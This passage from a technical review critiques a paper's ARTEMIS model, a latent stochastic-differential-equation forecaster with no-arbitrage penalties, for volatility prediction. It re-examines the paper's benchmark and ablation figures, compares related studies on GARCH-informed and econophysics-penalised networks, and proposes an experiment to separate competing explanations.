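where ∇V contains the slopes of V along each latent variable and ∇²V its second derivatives. This is the pricing equation of the previous section, extended to many variables and with a riskless rate of zero. The collocation points come from the simulated paths.

The other penalty discourages a high ratio of drift to diffusion. It is zero while the squared length of σ⁻¹μ stays below κ² and grows above that threshold. Ray interprets the ratio as a Sharpe ratio and argues that a model with a very high Sharpe ratio has probably fitted noise, since real markets rarely offer such profitable trades.

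### Poor forecasts of volatility

The volatility data came from a public competition run by the trading firm Optiver. Each example contains ten minutes of orders and trades in one share, which Ray converted into 600 one-second steps. The target was the logarithm of realised volatility, which measures how much the price moved.

| Forecast | Typical error | Rank correlation | Correct direction |
|---|---|---|---|
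| Transformer | 0.542 | 0.358 | 61.6% |
| ARTEMIS | 0.555 | −0.056 | 45.8% |
| LSTM | 0.557 | 0.000 | 0.0% |

Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the forecasts matches the order of the outcomes, on a scale from −1 to 1. ARTEMIS did slightly worse than chance. The LSTM's zeros suggest it gave the same forecast every time.

Ray offers several explanations for the result:

- The windows are long, so numerical errors in the simulated equation could accumulate.
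- Volatility depends on the size of price movements, whereas the design of ARTEMIS favours predicting their direction. The random steps also add noise to any predicted size.
- The data have only 7 inputs per step, compared with 79 and 85 in the other two financial datasets, and a Transformer may make better use of so few.
- The penalties come from the dynamics of prices, "potentially imposing irrelevant constraints on a latent state" that has to predict volatility.

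Ray did not train ARTEMIS on the Optiver data without the penalties, so we cannot tell from the result which of these explanations is right. The shortage of inputs is probably the weakest explanation, because ARTEMIS explained 81 percent of the variance on a temperature-forecasting task with only 4 inputs.

The table also makes it hard to see how little any of the models learned. R² compares a model's squared error with that of always predicting the average, so the published errors and R² values imply that predicting the average would have given a typical error of 0.550. The Transformer's error was a little over 1 percent lower than this, and ARTEMIS's was 1 percent higher.

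Yet volatility is fairly easy to predict over ten minutes, because a turbulent ten minutes is usually followed by another. A copy of Optiver's tutorial for the competition, *Optiver Realized Volatility Prediction*, includes a rule that predicts the same volatility as in the previous ten minutes. Its typical error was 33 percent of the true value. In slides from the Erdős Institute, which trains researchers in data science, the same rule had an error of 34 percent, compared with 79 percent for predicting each share's own average and 111 percent for predicting the average over all shares.

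These percentage errors are not directly comparable with Ray's errors in logarithms, but the gap is large enough to suggest that all the models in Ray's benchmark missed the main signal. That signal is past volatility, which can be computed from the inputs by squaring the one-second returns and adding them up. Results from models that have not learned to do this are weak evidence about whether a no-arbitrage penalty makes volatility harder to predict.

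Ray may also have had too little data. Ray used 3,830 windows, 2,298 of them for training. According to the tutorial, 107 of the competition's 112 shares have exactly 3,830 windows, so Ray probably used a single share. Ray describes the target as the volatility of the input window itself, but the competition asked for the volatility of the following ten minutes. Ray also says the training and test data were split in chronological order, but Optiver had shuffled the windows' time labels.

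### An ablation that may measure a constant guess

Ray tested the components of ARTEMIS on DSLOB, a synthetic dataset that imitates trading during a market crash. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

| Version of ARTEMIS | Typical error | Correct direction | Rank correlation | Share of common-sign guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.267 | 64.9% | −0.059 | almost 100% |
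| No Feynman–Kac penalty | 0.072 | 50.3% | −0.047 | 51% |
| No ratio cap | 0.069 | 56.8% | −0.022 | 73% |
| Neither penalty | 0.040 | 41.8% | 0.031 | 22% |
| No consistency loss | 0.153 | 37.5% | −0.056 | 8% |
| No stochastic equation | 0.022 | 64.6% | −0.075 | 99% |
| Simple network instead | 1.849 | 35.0% | 0.009 | 0% |

Removing both penalties cut the typical error by 85 percent but lowered the share of directions predicted correctly from 64.9 to 41.8 percent. Ray concludes that the penalties are essential for predicting direction and that ARTEMIS trades accuracy about size for accuracy about direction.

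The version without the stochastic equation contradicts this conclusion, because it had the lowest error and kept almost all of the directional accuracy. Both penalties act on the equation's drift and diffusion, so this version presumably had neither. A model can therefore reach nearly the same directional accuracy without any price-derived law.

The directional scores may not measure skill. In the main comparison on DSLOB, ARTEMIS scored 64.96 percent and a variant of the Transformer scored 35.04 percent, as did the simple network in the ablation. The two figures add up to exactly 100, as they would if 64.96 percent of the test outcomes had the same sign, ARTEMIS always predicted that sign, and the other two models always predicted the opposite one.

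The same idea can account for the scores in between. If a model predicts the common sign a fraction f of the time, without regard to the actual outcome, its expected accuracy is

0.6496f + 0.3504(1 − f)

which always lies between 35 and 65 percent. Every directional score on DSLOB, in both of Ray's tables, falls within this range. The last column of the table gives the f that would produce each score. On this reading, the version without penalties did "worse than random" because it predicted the common sign only 22 percent of the time. The rank correlations, all close to zero, fit the same reading. This is an inference from the published scores, and a count of how many predictions had each sign would confirm or refute it.

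The errors are also very large for the data. Working backwards from the error and R² in each of the seven rows of the ablation gives a typical error of about 0.0096 for always predicting the average. The full model's error was 28 times that, the error without penalties was 4 times that, and the best version's error was more than twice that. Removing the penalties therefore made a very bad forecast of the size of volatility less bad, which is weak evidence about how the penalties would affect a model that works.

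It is unclear whether these models predicted volatility. The target for DSLOB is log volatility in Ray's summary of the datasets, but the return on the share in a figure caption. The account of the training describes a classification task, and the discussion treats the result as accuracy in predicting the direction of prices. The target's typical spread of 0.0096 is more natural for returns than for log volatility, which had a spread of 0.55 in the Optiver data. If the target was returns, the ablation provides no evidence about predicting volatility from a latent state shaped by price laws, and if it was volatility, the conclusions about price direction do not follow.

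Other figures disagree too:

- The full model's error on DSLOB is 0.036 in the main comparison and 0.267 in the ablation.
- The text gives 96.0 percent directional accuracy on the temperature task and calls it the best of all the models. The table gives 86.0 percent, behind the Transformer's 92.2 percent.
- The text says that removing the consistency loss raised the error to 0.153, but the full model's error was higher.
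- Ray reports five training runs and a significance level below 0.01 from a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With five pairs of runs, the smallest p-value that this test can produce is 1/32, or about 0.03, so the test must have compared something else.

### A pricing equation that any dynamics can satisfy

Even if the published figures are all correct, it is doubtful that the Feynman–Kac penalty made the latent state obey no-arbitrage, because nothing requires V to match a real price. If V is constant, all its derivatives are zero, so the residual is zero for any drift and diffusion.

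A non-constant V can also make the residual zero. Suppose a single latent variable z has a constant drift of 3, and let V = z + 3(T − t), where T is the end of the window. Then ∂V/∂t is −3, the drift term is 3 × 1 and the second derivative is zero, so the residual is zero. For a drift of −10, the same formula works with −10 in place of 3. In general, V can be the expected value of any function of the final state, given the present state. Such a V exists for any reasonably well-behaved drift and diffusion, so a freely learned V need not restrict them.

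Ray recognises part of this difficulty in the appendix, noting that forcing the residual to zero with the real-world drift would rule out any risk premium, and that the residual should be small for many functions V. But the implementation uses a single V, which Ray grants is "not sufficient for full no-arbitrage".

Fixing V to the price of a share would create the opposite problem, because the penalty would push the forecast drift to the riskless rate, which is zero here. A better model would learn separate real-world and risk-neutral drifts with the same diffusion, as the bond models do, and require V to match observed prices.

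The penalty can still affect training while V adjusts. Suppose the drift is 3 and V has a slope of 2 along z and does not change with time, so the residual is 6. The squared residual is 36, and its gradient is 24 with respect to the drift and 36 with respect to the slope. A gradient descent step of size 0.01 lowers the drift to 2.76 and the slope to 1.64, which reduces the residual to about 4.5. If V becomes completely flat, the penalty stops acting on the drift, but the drift has already moved. The penalty may therefore have changed the ablation results by disturbing training, without adding any information about prices.

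The ratio cap restricts the dynamics, but it may not do so helpfully. With a drift of 3, a diffusion of 1 and a cap of 2 on their ratio, the optimiser can satisfy the cap by lowering the drift to 2. It can also keep the drift and raise the diffusion to 1.5, which increases the variance of the simulated path's final state after one unit of time from 1 to 2.25. ARTEMIS makes each training prediction from one simulated path, and if it does the same in testing, this extra variance adds directly to the forecast error.

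That would fit with the error falling from 0.267 to 0.069 when Ray removed the cap, but it does not explain why removing the Feynman–Kac penalty instead lowered the error almost as much.

The cap is also stricter than it looks because it applies to the sum of the squared ratios of all 64 latent variables. With Ray's suggested cap of 2 and a diagonal σ, the squared ratios can average at most 4/64, which corresponds to a ratio of 0.25 per variable. The latent variables also do not represent assets that anyone can buy, so their ratios are not the Sharpe ratios of real trades, and a limit that makes sense for a trading strategy has no obvious meaning for them.

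Other latent models tie their equations more closely to data. *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for Entropy Prediction in Heterogeneous Systems* (2026) infers the drift and diffusion of share returns using the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how the probability distribution of a random process changes over time. Here the distribution is that of the returns, and the loss requires its total probability to be 1, which rules out the trivial solution of zero everywhere. The inferred diffusion rose during the 2008 financial crisis and in March 2020, as it should.

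Even a well-anchored equation may not determine every parameter. If a process always has the same normal distribution with variance 1, its drift could be −kx and its squared diffusion 2k for any positive k. Determining k requires data on how the process moves from one moment to the next.

*Bridging Structured Knowledge and Data* describes a method that links latent parameters to option-pricing theory and predicts option prices. On more than twenty years of S&P 500 index options, the method priced new data more accurately than both flexible neural networks and classical pricing models. The gains were modest in calm markets and larger in volatile ones. This is a favourable case for a price law because the law governs the quantity being predicted.

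### Penalties derived from volatility itself

If a price law hurts volatility forecasts because it is irrelevant, a law about volatility might do better. *Do Econophysics-Inspired Inputs Improve Neural Covariance Forecasting?* (Ranco, 2026) provides the most carefully controlled test of such a law. The data were one-minute prices of 29 large US shares over 545 trading days. Small neural networks forecast the next day's covariance matrix, which describes how volatile each share is and how much the shares move together.

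The penalty assumes that log volatility drifts back towards its average, so tomorrow's distance from it should be a fixed fraction of today's. Ranco trained the same network with four penalty weights and scored it on 231 later days in 11 consecutive periods, averaging three training runs. The score is a standard loss for covariance forecasts, where lower is better.

| Penalty weight | Loss on later days |
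|---|---|
| 0 | 0.319 |
| 0.1 | 0.324 |
| 1 | 0.334 |
| 10 | 0.367 |

Tuning on the validation data gave a weight of zero in all 11 periods. To check that no later information had leaked into training, Ranco also replaced all the data from the first test day onwards with absurd values, and the first trained model stayed exactly the same.

The penalty is itself flawed, so this result does not by itself show that relevance is not enough. Suppose log volatility is 0.5 above its average and the law's fraction is 0.9, so the law predicts 0.45 for tomorrow. If bad news arrives and the right forecast for tomorrow becomes 0.8, the penalty counts the 0.35 difference as a violation. Real volatility that follows the law also receives random shocks, and Ranco confirms that, for a simulated process that obeys the law, the main part of the penalty equals the variance of these shocks. A forecast that never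 changes has no penalty. The loss therefore favours flat forecasts, as the residual penalty did in Shah's flow experiments.

Xu, Liechty and colleagues (2024) obtained a much better result in *GARCH-Informed Neural Networks for Volatility Prediction in Financial Markets*. GARCH is a standard statistical model in which today's variance equals a constant, plus a multiple of yesterday's squared surprise in returns, plus a multiple of yesterday's variance. Xu and colleagues trained an LSTM to match both the measured variance and the GARCH model's forecast, and tested it on share indices from June 2013 to May 2022. The table gives R² for two of these indices.

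| Model | S&P 500 | Dow Jones |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM alone | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| GARCH alone | 0.299 | 0.266 |
| LSTM trained only on GARCH forecasts | 0.319 | 0.295 |
| LSTM trained on both | 0.329 | 0.339 |

The best mixture gave the GARCH forecasts 99 percent of the weight in the loss. This may have worked because the forecasts served as less noisy labels. Xu and colleagues measured each day's variance by a single squared surprise. If the true variance is 1 and returns are normally distributed, that measurement averages 1, with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so it is mostly noise. A GARCH forecast is much smoother because it combines many past days. Replacing the GARCH forecasts with a plain moving average of past squared surprises would show how much the GARCH equation contributed.

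The difference in noise could also explain why the two studies disagree. Ranco calculated volatility from five-minute returns, which measure it far more precisely than one daily return does, and started with a strong plain network. As in the tank example, there was less noise for a penalty to remove. Xu and colleagues also chose the weight by its performance on the NASDAQ index in the same years as their other tests. Because these indices move together, the choice used some information about the test period.

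### An experiment to separate the explanations

Ray promises to release the code and data, but neither the release nor an independent replication seems to have appeared by early December 2026. The most immediate question is whether the penalties caused the original failure, and a small experiment with the code would settle it. Someone could train ARTEMIS on the Optiver data with both penalties, with each one alone and with neither, using past volatility as an additional input. If all four versions did equally well, the penalties were not the cause.

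Testing whether irrelevance in particular does harm requires a larger experiment that crosses penalties with targets. The same latent model would predict either a price or a volatility, and would train with one of three penalties or none:

- A price-derived penalty, with separate real-world and risk-neutral drifts and a V that has to match observed option prices.
- A volatility-derived penalty, applied to forecasts made on the same day for successive future days. If log volatility is now 0.5 above its average and the fraction is 0.9, the forecasts should be 0.45, 0.405 and so on. This version does not penalise a forecast for responding to news.
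- A placebo with the same form as the price-derived penalty, but with V matched to option prices from randomly chosen other days.

The choice of targets matters as much as the choice of penalties. The price target should be the present price of an option left out of the training data, because no-arbitrage places few restrictions on future returns. The volatility target should be realised volatility rather than implied volatility, which no-arbitrage restricts directly, as in the surfaces that Rodriguez Manzi studied.

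All three penalties should start with gradients of the same average size, so that none has an advantage from its scale alone. With five positive weights for each penalty, an unpenalised version, two targets and ten training runs of each, the experiment needs 16 × 2 × 10 = 320 runs. The main explanations predict different patterns:

| Explanation | Price target | Volatility target |
|---|---|---|
| The price law is relevant only to prices | Price penalty beats the placebo and no penalty | Price penalty does no better than the placebo |
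| Any penalty acts as a regulariser | All three help about equally | All three help about equally |
| Any penalty makes training harder | All three do harm | All three do harm |
| A volatility law is relevant to volatility | No clear prediction | Volatility penalty beats the placebo and no penalty |

The price penalty may not harm volatility forecasts even if the price law is irrelevant to volatility. Ray's suggestion holds only if the penalised model forecasts volatility worse than the unpenalised one. If the placebo does just as much harm, the cause is the presence of an additional loss rather than anything specific to prices. Recording whether the gradients of the penalty and the forecast loss conflict would help show how the harm arises.

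The first version should use simulated markets, where the experimenter knows the true volatility and can make the price law hold exactly. This would rule out noisy quotes or a false law as causes of the result. The experimenter could then repeat the test on real shares. *Forecasting Realized Volatility with Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) uses the VOLARE dataset, which has daily volatility measures based on five-minute returns for 40 shares from 2015 to 2026. The data cover both the calm years from 2017 to 2019 and the COVID-19 shock, so they would also allow a test under changed conditions. The experimenter would have to add matching option prices.

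The scores should include the error relative to always predicting the average, and a comparison with a simple regression on past volatility. In Ranco's study, a regression on daily, weekly and monthly averages of past volatility scored 0.324, which was not statistically significantly different from the neural network's 0.319. If a latent model can't match this regression, it has not yet learned the basic pattern in volatility, so adding or removing a penalty would reveal little about whether the law is relevant.
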